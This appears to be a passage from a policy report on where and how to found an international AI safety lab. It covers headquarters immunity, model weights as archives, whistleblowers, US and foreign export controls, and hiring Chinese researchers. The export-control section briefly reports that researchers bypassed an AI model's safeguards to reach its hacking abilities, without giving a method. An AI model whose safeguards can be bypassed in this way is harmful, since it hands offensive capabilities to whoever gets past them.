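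The special status Switzerland grants a foundation applies only in Switzerland. The Global Fund has a separate agreement on privileges and immunities meant to protect it in other countries, but that agreement entered into force only in April 2019 (Global Fund, 2019), more than 14 years after the Swiss one. A Zurich foundation that opened a branch in London would probably be an ordinary employer there.

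An ordinary national charity or company has no immunity anywhere. Switzerland can still give international charities subsidies, tax relief and simpler procedures for hiring foreigners. It also has an intermediate category for bodies such as the World Anti-Doping Agency and the World Economic Forum. Their foreign staff can get legitimation cards, but only if they don't already have a Swiss permit, according to the Swiss Mission in Geneva's *Guidelines regarding the issuance of legitimation cards* (2016).

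### How long each form takes

| Institution | Form | Starting point | Agreement with host signed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Treaty | UNESCO resolution, 1950 | Switzerland, June 1955 | 5 years |
| ITER | Treaty | Formal negotiations, 2001 | France, November 2007 | 6 years |
| SKA Observatory | Treaty | Treaty negotiations, 2015 | United Kingdom, February 2021 | Over 5 years |
| Gavi | Partnership, later a foundation | Launch, 2000 | Switzerland, June 2009 | 9 years |
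| Global Fund | Foundation | Creation, 2002 | Switzerland, December 2004 | Nearly 3 years |
| IFFEd | Foundation | Creation, 2023 | Switzerland, December 2025 | 2 to 3 years |
| ALIPH | Foundation | Creation, 2017 | Switzerland, October 2017 | Under a year |

The SKA Observatory runs a radio-telescope project from England. IFFEd finances education in poorer countries, and ALIPH protects cultural heritage in war zones.

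Much of the delay for treaty bodies comes after the states sign. CERN's convention took 15 months to enter into force and ITER's took 11. According to UKRI's *UK ratifies SKA Observatory Convention*, the SKA convention needed five ratifications, including those of all three host countries. Britain, which hosts the headquarters, supplied the last of these 21 months after the signing. The host of a lab founded by treaty could delay it in the same way.

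How long a foundation waits for an agreement depends mostly on when it asks. Gavi had less need for separate status because Unicef hosted it for years. The Global Fund's board asked Switzerland for an agreement in June 2003, according to its *Legal Status Update* (2003), and got it 18 months later. ALIPH's case suggests a foundation with strong government support can get its agreement within months.

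Work can start before the treaty is in place. European governments created a provisional council for CERN in February 1952, and a British non-profit company designed the SKA telescopes for almost a decade before the observatory took over. AI is moving too quickly for a safety lab to spend five years on legal arrangements before it hires anyone, so it could start as a company or foundation and convert later. Its first recruits would need ordinary visas, however. The early documents should also provide for the later transfer of staff, contracts and computers.

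Governments can agree on a treaty quickly when they need to. Britain, Italy and Japan signed one in December 2023 to set up an organisation to run their joint fighter-jet programme. The British order granting the organisation's immunities followed in 2024 and appears in the UK Parliament's *International Organisations Act 1968 Work packageable things*.

### What each host can grant

| Host | Legal basis | Who can get full status | Who grants it | Parliament's role |
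|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Host State Act, 2007 | Intergovernmental organisations and similar institutions, including some foundations | Federal Council (the government) | No vote on each agreement |
| United Kingdom | International Organisations Act, 1968 | Organisations that Britain and at least one other state have joined | Government, by Order in Council | Both houses approve the draft order |
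| United States | International Organizations Immunities Act, 1945 | Public international organisations in which the US takes part | President, by executive order | Participation needs a treaty or an act of Congress |
| France | A treaty with each organisation | Normally intergovernmental organisations | Government negotiates | Both chambers usually vote on ratification |
| Canada | Foreign Missions and International Organizations Act, 1991 | Intergovernmental organisations with at least two member states | Cabinet, by order | No vote on each order |
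| Singapore | International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act, 1948 | Mostly intergovernmental organisations | President, on the cabinet's advice | No vote in advance |

Switzerland is the most flexible of the six. Its parliament had to approve CERN's agreement in 1955, but the Federal Council can now decide alone after consulting the canton. Switzerland can also offer an interest-free building loan repayable over up to 50 years. Zurich would be a slightly unusual choice under this law. The Swiss Mission in Geneva's *The 46 organisations and secretariats in Switzerland* (2025) lists 28 bodies with full headquarters agreements, all with Swiss offices in or around Geneva, Bern or Basel. The Act does not favour those cities, but Zurich's officials would have less experience with such agreements.

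Britain's *International Organisations Act 1968* is much stricter about form. If Britain isn't a member of an organisation, the government can give it only legal capacity and relief from taxes on income and capital gains, and only if at least two other states belong to it. (Bodies that deal with commodities are an exception.) An organisation that Britain does belong to gets no more privileges than an international agreement requires, so founders who want a London lab to have inviolable archives need to include that in the treaty. British immigration law usually exempts staff who have immunity under an order made under the Act.

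In Canada, a Montreal lab would also need to negotiate with Quebec, which collects its own income tax. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency based in the city, has a separate agreement with the province.

The United States can offer the lab's foreign staff a way around most of its visa problems, but only if it first joins the lab. Foreign staff of a designated organisation can come on a G-4 visa, which involves no lottery and no $100,000 payment. They pay no federal income tax on their salaries, and their partners can apply to work.

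International organisations have less immunity from lawsuits in the United States than they used to. The 1945 Act gives them the same immunity as foreign governments, which was then almost complete. In 1976 Congress let people sue foreign governments over their commercial activities in the United States. Many courts assumed that international organisations kept the earlier, broader immunity until *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). Indian farmers and fishermen had sued the corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to companies, over a coal-fired power station it had helped finance with a $450 million loan. The Supreme Court ruled 7–1 that the corporation had only the immunity that foreign governments have today.

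The villagers still lost, because lower courts then found that their case was mainly about conduct in India. A lab in San Francisco would be more exposed to lawsuits, since it would rent offices and buy computing power there. The Supreme Court noted that an organisation's founding treaty can provide broader immunity. To have that protection in the Bay Area, the lab's founders would need the United States to accept it in the treaty.

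### Would model weights count as archives?

In 1955 Switzerland agreed to treat CERN's archives as inviolable, with paper records in mind. The Global Fund's agreement extends this protection to "data storage media" that the fund owns or holds, wherever they are. Under similar wording, a server holding model weights in the lab's building would almost certainly be inviolable. The police could not seize it, and a court could not order the lab to give a copy of the weights to someone suing the model's developer.

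This protection might reassure an AI company, but it shields weights only from public authorities, not from thieves or foreign intelligence services. It also doesn't replace any export licence needed to send the weights abroad. If the lab leaked the model, the company couldn't sue it in the host's courts. Companies would therefore probably ask for a contract in which the lab accepted binding arbitration and waived its immunity from enforcement of the award.

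Protection also depends on where the lab keeps the weights. An agreement with Switzerland doesn't bind American courts, so weights on rented servers in Virginia would have no protection there unless the United States had granted it as well. The lab might also lose protection for what it shares. In a 1988 case about the International Tin Council, an intergovernmental body in London, Britain's highest court held that documents passed to outsiders with the council's authority were no longer part of its archives. The same reasoning could apply to a copy of a model that the lab gave to a university. The agreement should name model weights explicitly and cover copies that contractors hold for the lab.

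### Liability and whistleblowers

The Tin Council also shows how immunity and separate legal personality can harm an organisation's creditors. It ran out of money in October 1985, owing banks and metal brokers about £900 million. British courts held that its member states were not liable for its debts, and the creditors eventually settled for £182.5 million, about a fifth of their losses.

Some people feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, and sued to stop it. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, found that jurisdictional obstacles had kept every lawsuit from reaching a judgment on the merits, and noted that CERN is immune from suit in both host countries. The fear was unfounded, but a lab that deliberately drew dangerous behaviour out of AI models could face a more reasonable complaint. If the lab had similar immunity, its neighbours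 would have no obvious court to hear that complaint.

The lab still has reasons to seek immunity. The Global Fund wanted it partly because the scale of its grants exposed it to large claims (Aziz, 2009, *Privileges and immunities of global public-private partnerships*). Immunity would also protect the lab's researchers. CERN's staff are immune for what they say and write in their official work, and the same rule would prevent an AI company from suing a researcher in the host state's courts over a damning evaluation.

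A whistleblower who told a newspaper that managers had covered up a leak would probably lack the immunity staff have for official acts. If the lab then dismissed them, its own immunity could stop them from using the host's employment courts and whistleblower laws. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted such immunity partly because workers had reasonable alternative means to protect their rights. CERN's staff, for example, can take employment disputes to a tribunal run by the International Labour Organization.

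That tribunal can compensate a wronged employee, but it was not set up to investigate whether a lab is safe. The founding treaty should let staff report dangers directly to the council and to an outside inspector, and forbid retaliation. It should also require insurance and arbitration for people the lab harms. Switzerland already requires a suitable way to settle private disputes when it signs a headquarters agreement. If the lab's members enforce these provisions, immunity need not leave staff or the public much worse off.

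### Can the host change its mind?

Hosts can lawfully end these agreements. Either side can terminate CERN's agreement with two years' notice if talks on revising it fail. The Global Fund's agreement has the same notice period but doesn't require talks to fail first. Switzerland can also revoke privileges if it finds abuse. In the United States, the 1945 Act lets the president revoke an organisation's designation at any time, for abuse "or for any other reason". A lab there would be safer if a treaty granted its privileges, though a president could try to withdraw from the treaty too.

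A host state can obstruct an organization's work without ending their headquarters agreement. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved a meeting from New York to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 the United States kept out the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, who addressed the assembly by video. The dispute is partly about how far security concerns limit the UN's 1947 headquarters agreement with the United States. CERN's agreement leaves room for a similar disagreement, because it lets Switzerland take any precautions Swiss security requires. Switzerland must consult CERN as quickly as circumstances allow, and the two are then supposed to agree on how to protect CERN's interests.

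Some interference by the host state is legitimate. ITER's founding treaty requires the organisation to obey French nuclear safety law, and in January 2022 the French regulator withheld permission to continue assembling the reactor. A host might similarly insist that its rules on dangerous AI apply inside the lab. Founders should probably accept this, because few governments would allow research on dangerous models in a building that safety inspectors could not enter.

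Chatham House admires CERN's political insulation, some of which surely comes from Switzerland's wish to remain an attractive host. No clause in a headquarters agreement can guarantee that another host state will share that wish. Founders can at least negotiate a long notice period and the right to take the lab's staff, computers and model weights to another member state if the agreement ends.

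## Export controls on staff, models and chips in each host country

In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague counts as exporting it to that colleague's country, so a safety lab can break export law without sending anything abroad. None of the other five host countries has a general rule like this, but American controls also apply to American technology overseas, so a lab in Zurich or Singapore that studies an American company's model has to obey them too. As of December 2026, the American control list has no entry for model weights as such, but in June the Commerce Department showed that it can impose a licence requirement on one company's models overnight.

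### The American deemed-export rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Its *Part 734* defines a deemed export as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. A release can be an inspection that reveals the technology or a spoken or written exchange of it, so sharing a screen or talking at a whiteboard could be enough. The rule does not cover hardware or object code, the form of a program that computers run. A foreign researcher in San Francisco can therefore use an advanced chip without a licence, as long as nobody reveals how to design or make one.

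American citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum are exempt from the American deemed-export rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The rules treat everyone else according to their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a researcher born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Someone on an H-1B or student visa remains a foreign person, however long they have lived in the United States. The separate American rules on weapons technology are stricter, because they count a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains.

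A deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the person's country would need one. This depends on how the control list classifies the technology, the country, and whether the recipient or intended use raises concern. Most unlisted technology can go to most countries without a licence. Whoever releases the technology must apply for the licence, and the government in principle has 90 days to decide. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so companies and universities tend to be cautious when the classification is unclear.

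Export controls also depend on the lab's legal form. The American definition of a foreign person includes international organisations, so a San Francisco company that gave controlled technology to a treaty-based lab in the same city would be releasing it to a foreign person, even if everyone who worked at the lab was American. An American non-profit would avoid this problem but would not have the visa and tax privileges of an international organisation.

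### Where the research exclusion ends

Much of a safety lab's work would fall outside these controls. With a few exceptions for encryption and firearms, they do not apply to unclassified technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. A model whose weights are freely available on the internet should meet this test. The same exclusion covers a manuscript that researchers send to foreign co-authors or reviewers, if they intend to publish it.

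The other important exclusion covers the results of fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share widely. It applies only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on the results for proprietary or national security reasons. A team that studies an open model and intends to publish everything it finds can discuss its results with colleagues of any nationality.

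The exclusion applies to what the research produces, but not to controlled technology that somebody gives the researchers for the work. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns staff that they must check technology from sponsors and other outsiders separately. If a company gives a lab an unpublished model's weights and training notes under a confidentiality agreement, the lab's paper about the model may be exempt, but the weights and notes are not.

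A confidentiality agreement can also put the paper's exemption at risk. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020) tells staff that signing one related to research makes that research subject to export control. This is sensible advice for people who might sign something without reading it, but it is stricter than the regulation, which lets a sponsor review a draft to protect its patents or to make sure the paper doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information it supplied. A Commerce Department brochure reproduced by Cal State East Bay says the same, and adds that if the sponsor's review leads to restrictions on publication, the restricted information may become subject to export control.

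An AI company could therefore ask the lab to remove the size of its model from a paper. If the company could also veto an embarrassing result, the exclusion would no longer cover that result. The exception for reviews applies to sponsors of the research, so a company that only lends a model should perhaps formally become a sponsor.

Safety researchers will sometimes want to keep a result secret themselves. If they found a reliable way to make a model explain how to produce a biological weapon, they would be right not to publish it. But once a lab decides to restrict a result, the exclusion no longer applies. The control list covers some technology for making dangerous pathogens, so the lab might need a licence before its foreign staff could continue discussing their own discovery in detail. The lab should decide in advance who would handle such findings.

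### Model weights and chips since January 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have controlled exports of both chips and models. It would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States or 18 favoured places. Those places included Britain, France and Canada but not Switzerland or Singapore, where a lab would have faced limits on the number of advanced chips it could import.

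The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule stayed in the regulations until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change removed the control list's entry for model weights.

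Closed weights in the United States can still come under the general export regulations, so a company would have to check whether an older entry applies, such as those for hacking tools. An ordinary language model probably needs no licence for most recipients.

The government can also require a licence for something not on the list. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its new Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The department reportedly acted after an American company told officials that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to their hacking abilities.

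Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). On 26 June a second letter exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and of certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos. Four days later the department withdrew the controls altogether, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic did not do these things (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

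Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had used letters like this fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. But a restriction on every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

The letter's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone query a model over the internet is not a release, because the user sees only its answers, never the weights or source code. The government could reply that people can train a copy of a model on its answers (distillation). But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though people can reconstruct source code from it with some effort. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau itself had treated remote use of software as outside its controls, provided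 that no code or technology was transferred.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department withdrew the controls a week later. A lab that relies on API access should plan for another such letter, especially since some officials seem to like the idea. Stan (2026) reported in October that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had endorsed export controls as a way to restrain AI companies.

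Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. They do not need one if the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States and the exporter files certain reports. An international lab in Singapore would therefore need a licence for its own chips, or would have to rent computing from an American company's data centre there. Labs in London, Paris, Zurich and Montreal would not need a licence for ordinary purchases.

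### How American rules follow the lab abroad

Technology that leaves the United States remains subject to American export controls. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and releasing it abroad to a citizen of a third country is a deemed re-export. If someone at a Zurich lab shows an American company's training code to a Chinese colleague, American law normally treats this as sending the code from Switzerland to China.

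But labs abroad have exemptions that labs in the United States do not. A Zurich lab authorised to hold some technology can share it with anyone whose country could receive it without a licence. It can also share it with permanent employees who hold citizenship only in certain friendly countries, which include Switzerland, Britain, France, Canada and India, but not Singapore.

A permanent employee from China can also have access without a separate licence, under stricter conditions. One option is for the employee to get a security clearance from the host government. The other is for the lab to screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. It then has to obtain a non-disclosure agreement, keep records for at least five years and show them to American officials on request. (An intergovernmental lab would have to agree to this despite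 its inviolable archives.)

The regulation does not bar anyone on nationality alone, but anyone with substantive contacts is presumed to be a risk unless the bureau decides otherwise. These contacts include regular travel to China, a home there and continuing contact with Chinese nationals. A researcher who flies to China every year to see their parents might well fail to qualify for the exemption. The exemption also covers only people with jobs of at least a year or similar long-term contracts, which would exclude short-term visiting fellows.

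A lab can send unclassified technology abroad and store it on a foreign cloud server without this counting as an export, if the data has strong end-to-end encryption and nobody deliberately stores it in an embargoed country. Giving someone the decryption key counts as an export if that person would need a licence for the contents. A lab with several branches could therefore keep encrypted backups in most of them, while controlling who can open the files.

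Chips remain under American control as well, even if a factory in Taiwan made them, because the factory relies on American technology. The November rule also restricts what a data centre may do with them. The operator needs a licence to provide more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to organisations with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

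12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

A safety lab could exceed this limit if it gave a Chinese partner university access to a large share of its cluster. Its own Chinese employees would not count towards the limit, because the rule depends on where an organisation is headquartered. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centres could previously offer remote access even to customers in countries where exporting the chips themselves would have required a licence.

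American citizens and green-card holders must also follow some American rules wherever they work. They need a licence to support work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, on missiles, or for certain foreign military intelligence bodies. In May 2025 the bureau warned that such support could include helping to train AI models for Chinese organisations, if the person knows the models are for these purposes. Ordinary safety research should not cause difficulties, but a lab would need to check a Chinese partner's military ties before assigning Americans to a joint project.

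### The law in the other five host countries

The other hosts control technology mainly when it crosses their borders. The table shows their rules on dual-use technology as of 2025 and the American chip rules as of December 2026.

| Host | Licence to share listed technology with a foreign colleague on site? | Email and cloud transfers | American licence for advanced chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, depending on the colleague's country | Sending technology abroad counts as export; securely encrypted storage usually does not | Not applicable |
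| United Kingdom | Only if it is for weapons of mass destruction abroad | Count if the intended recipient is abroad | No |
| France | Generally no, though helping a visitor from outside the EU can need one if it is for weapons | Count when someone outside the EU receives the technology or can open it | No |
| Switzerland | No | Count if the technology goes abroad, even to the EU | No |
| Canada | No, though separate rules cover defence goods | Count if they disclose the technology outside Canada | No |
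| Singapore | No | Count, including access from abroad to files in Singapore | Yes, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company |

Paris has an advantage for a lab with branches elsewhere in the EU, because most dual-use technology can move between member states without a licence. Sending listed technology from London or Zurich to a colleague in Berlin is an export, although general licences cover many transfers to friendly countries.

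All five countries exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research". They define basic research in much the same way, as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. The definition comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 states coordinate their control lists. Singapore is not a member but follows similar lists.

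The American exclusion depends on whether researchers are free to publish, while the Swiss one depends on the purpose of the work. A study of how neural networks represent concepts would probably qualify under both. A tool for shutting down a misbehaving AI agent would probably not count as basic research in Zurich, even if the lab planned to publish it next month, but the public-domain exemption would apply once it was published.

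This difference would rarely matter to a safety lab. None of the five had put model weights on its control list by 2025, so most of the lab's work would not need an exemption. Research on listed subjects, such as encryption, hacking tools or dangerous pathogens, would need more care.

### One Chinese researcher in San Francisco and Zurich

Suppose an American company gives a lab the weights and training code of an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. A new member of the team is a Chinese citizen with no permanent residence elsewhere, who has a visa and a permanent job at the lab. If the lab is in San Francisco, it is an American non-profit.

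Neither exclusion applies to the model, because the company has not published it and has supplied it for the research. Giving the researcher access to the training code is a release. Giving access to the weights probably is too, since they are the technology itself, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. In San Francisco, this is a deemed export to China. In Zurich, there are two steps to check. The company exports the model from California to Switzerland, and the lab then releases it to a Chinese citizen, which is a deemed re-export unless an exemption applies.

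Whether anyone needs a licence depends on how the government controls that particular model.

| American controls on the model | San Francisco | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| No list entry or special letter applies | No licence | No licence |
| Licence required for China but not for Switzerland | Licence needed before the researcher has access | No licence if the researcher passes the screening |
| Licence required for every foreign person, as in June 2026 | Researcher needs a licence, but American colleagues can continue | Lab needs a licence before anyone there can use the model |

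The first row is the most likely in December 2026, if the company has classified the model correctly. The lab can ask the bureau to classify the model before making the job offer. If the researcher only queries the model through an API, the argument that no licence is needed is even stronger, unless the government sends another letter.

Zurich has an advantage in the second row because the screening exemption is not available inside the United States. That advantage would disappear if the researcher had a green card, because they would no longer count as a foreign person in San Francisco. In Zurich, permanent residence would make them count as Swiss.

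Swiss law adds no export restrictions while the researcher works in Zurich, because the technology stays in the country. If they opened the files on a laptop in Beijing, American law would treat this as a re-export to China, and they would also need a Swiss permit if the technology were on Switzerland's control list. The lab's immunity would not protect the company supplying the model, which would still be answerable in American courts and would probably stop supplying it.

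A worldwide restriction would do more damage in Zurich. A lab there could protect itself by keeping a small American non-profit branch, where US citizens and green-card holders could continue working on the model. But until a licence arrived, they could tell their colleagues in Zurich very little about the model's internals.

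## Admitting scientists from China and other rival states

More than half of the leading researchers in AI earned their first degree in China. If a lab cannot hire them, it loses access to much of the field's talent, and Beijing will have less reason to trust its findings. But hiring them may alarm American officials and AI companies, who fear theft, and the lab could lose access to the models it most needs to study. Founders cannot settle this alone, because the United States keeps tightening its entry rules and China now limits which of its AI experts may leave.

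### What exclusion would cost

The share of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022, according to MacroPolo, and was 57 percent in Carnegie's figures for 2025. Since 69 percent of these people work in China, compared with 41 percent of all the researchers Carnegie tracked, the share with a Chinese first degree among leading researchers outside China is

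0.57 × (1 − 0.69) ÷ (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.30.

A lab that turned away all researchers originally from China would lose three in ten of the leading researchers it might recruit outside China. A bar on Chinese citizens would exclude fewer of them, because many now have another nationality. These figures cover AI researchers in general, and nobody has published the same breakdown for safety specialists.

The United States depends on them even more. In 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Most who come to the country stay. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 Chinese-trained researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions,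 ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

People who know China's frontier models are much harder to find abroad. The Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford, studied the 356 researchers named on the seven main papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found that over half had never had an affiliation outside China. A lab that wanted to learn how Chinese developers test their models would have to deal with people who have spent their whole careers in China.

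The loss of legitimacy is harder to quantify. China would have little reason to trust tests run by a lab that refused to employ Chinese scientists.

The fear of theft has some basis. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI hardware while secretly working with Chinese firms. But American investigators have also pursued many innocent people. Time reports that the Justice Department charged more than two dozen academics under its "China Initiative", which began in 2018. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many prosecutions of Chinese researchers in those years collapsed, and that 42 percent of Chinese university researchers in a 2021 survey felt that the American government had racially profiled them.

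Companies may be stricter than the law. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve organisations that are more than half owned by companies based in China. A lab with China as one of 20 member states would pass that test, but AI companies would still not be obliged to give it access to their unreleased models.

### Barriers in the host states

The main American bar is *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020), which has no end date. It keeps out Chinese citizens seeking to do postgraduate study or research on a student (F) or exchange (J) visa if they have ever studied at, worked for or done research for an entity that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", or if such an entity currently funds them. The proclamation defines this strategy as acquiring foreign technology for the Chinese armed forces. The United States revoked the visas of around 1,000 Chinese scholars as a result,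 according to Time.

The proclamation does not cover H-1B or O-1A visas, or the G-4 visas given to staff of international organisations, so it would affect a lab's visiting fellows and future recruits more than its employees. It also exempts green-card holders and anyone the United States must admit under an international agreement. A lab founded by a treaty that the United States had joined could use the exemption for international agreements if the treaty promised entry to the lab's visitors.

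The proclamation names no entities, so consular officers have a lot of discretion. On 10 June 2026 the Pentagon published a list of 188 "Chinese military companies" that includes Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's main AI developers. Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* (2026) predicts that officers will refuse applicants with ties to the listed companies. This is one law firm's reading, and Alibaba is suing to get off the list. If the firm is right, a young researcher could be refused a visa because of an internship at Alibaba.

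The US government is also restricting joint research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American computer science, will bar its grant holders from collaborating with organisations on the government's restricted lists in the 2027 fiscal year, according to *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* (Hsiao, 2026). *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the NSF had until now judged such cases individually, and that the ban extends to the listed organisations' employees. A separate Pentagon list for research security now includes some of China's most prominent universities, according to *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. The NSF's rule would not bind a lab with no American grants, but it would bind the lab's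 partners at Stanford and Berkeley.

Chinese nationals made more than 5,000 visits to American national laboratories in the 2025 fiscal year. Two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, have introduced a bill, the GATE Act, to restrict this access, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026).

The other five hosts are less strict. The table gives their main checks as of 2025.

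| Host | Check on foreign researchers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS): clearance before postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects | Nationality; citizens of the EU, the US, Canada, Japan, Singapore and a few other countries are exempt |
| France | Ministry approval to work in a restricted zone of a laboratory | The zone; the check applies to French citizens too |
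| Canada | No federal grants for sensitive research, including some AI work, if a team member has ties to a listed institution | The institution; most on the list are Chinese, and the others are Iranian or Russian |
| Switzerland | No national scheme, but ETH Zurich screens applicants | Country, earlier institutions, funding and field |
| Singapore | No published scheme for AI researchers | Not applicable |

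The UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) covers Chinese, Russian and Indian applicants. Clearance takes six weeks or more and is required for many research jobs on a Skilled Worker visa, but not for jobs on a Global Talent visa. This would give a London lab another reason to seek approved status for the Global Talent route.

American law can also affect an organisation's work with people who never enter the country. On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS, an AI conference whose foundation is under American jurisdiction, published a handbook that seemed to bar submissions from anyone at an institution under American sanctions. The handbook linked to a search tool that covered more sanctions lists than NeurIPS had to follow. Four days later NeurIPS apologised and narrowed the rule, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). The same day, the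 China Association for Science and Technology announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding scholars to attend and would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as major achievements in applications for its own projects. The dispute continued after the apology, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). A lab incorporated in California could lose Chinese partners if its lawyers made a similar mistake.

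### China's limits on leaving

China's cabinet, the State Council, brought new border rules into force on 15 September 2026. Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), in Sinocism's translation, lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum length for the ban. Authorities can also stop citizens who broke the law abroad and endangered national security from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. Officials normally have to give their reasons in writing, but they can withhold notice to protect national security, so a researcher might learn of a ban only at the airport.

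Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that people can be banned from travelling only for a violation, not just because of their job or employer. They still advise companies to check for export-control problems before staff take long-term posts overseas or join foreign research projects. China's internet regulator has also told the public that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear (ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials can define the offences vaguely, and that outsiders will learn how they use the rules only from actual cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

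China's limits on travel reportedly go further in practice than its published rules. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 28 September, according to which the government has restricted foreign travel since early 2026 by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives reportedly need permission for even a short trip abroad, and officials plan to add more people to the list of those restricted. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the government has published no such list. The report links the restrictions to Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore start-up with Chinese roots. Beijing blocked the purchase in April.

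Senior people at Chinese AI companies are therefore among the least likely to be able to join a lab abroad, whatever visa it offers. New graduates have a better chance, and Bloomberg suggests that ambitious ones may now leave early in their careers. Those who leave take a risk whenever they visit family in China, since a dispute over what they shared abroad could stop them from leaving again. The lab's immunity in its host state would not protect them there. If China joined the lab, the founding treaty could require it to let staff come and go, but the other members would have few ways to enforce this.

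### Is safety research safe to share?

Supporters of cooperation argue that a safer model in a rival country benefits everyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that some safety advances give little competitive edge, and compares sharing them to Boeing and Airbus sharing aviation safety information while competing for customers. The United States set a Cold War precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

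Sceptics reply that AI safety research often makes models more capable. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It began as alignment research but also made language models much more useful. Evaluations raise a similar problem, because testers look for ways to improve a model's performance in order to measure the most it can do. Developers then adopted one of these methods, telling the model to think step by step, to improve their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also helps anyone who wants that ability to measure their progress towards it.

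Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks in working with a rival: the work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They consider it relatively safe to work together on verification, such as methods for confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and on common protocols, which mostly record what everybody already knows. They consider shared infrastructure and model evaluations riskier but don't rule out either.

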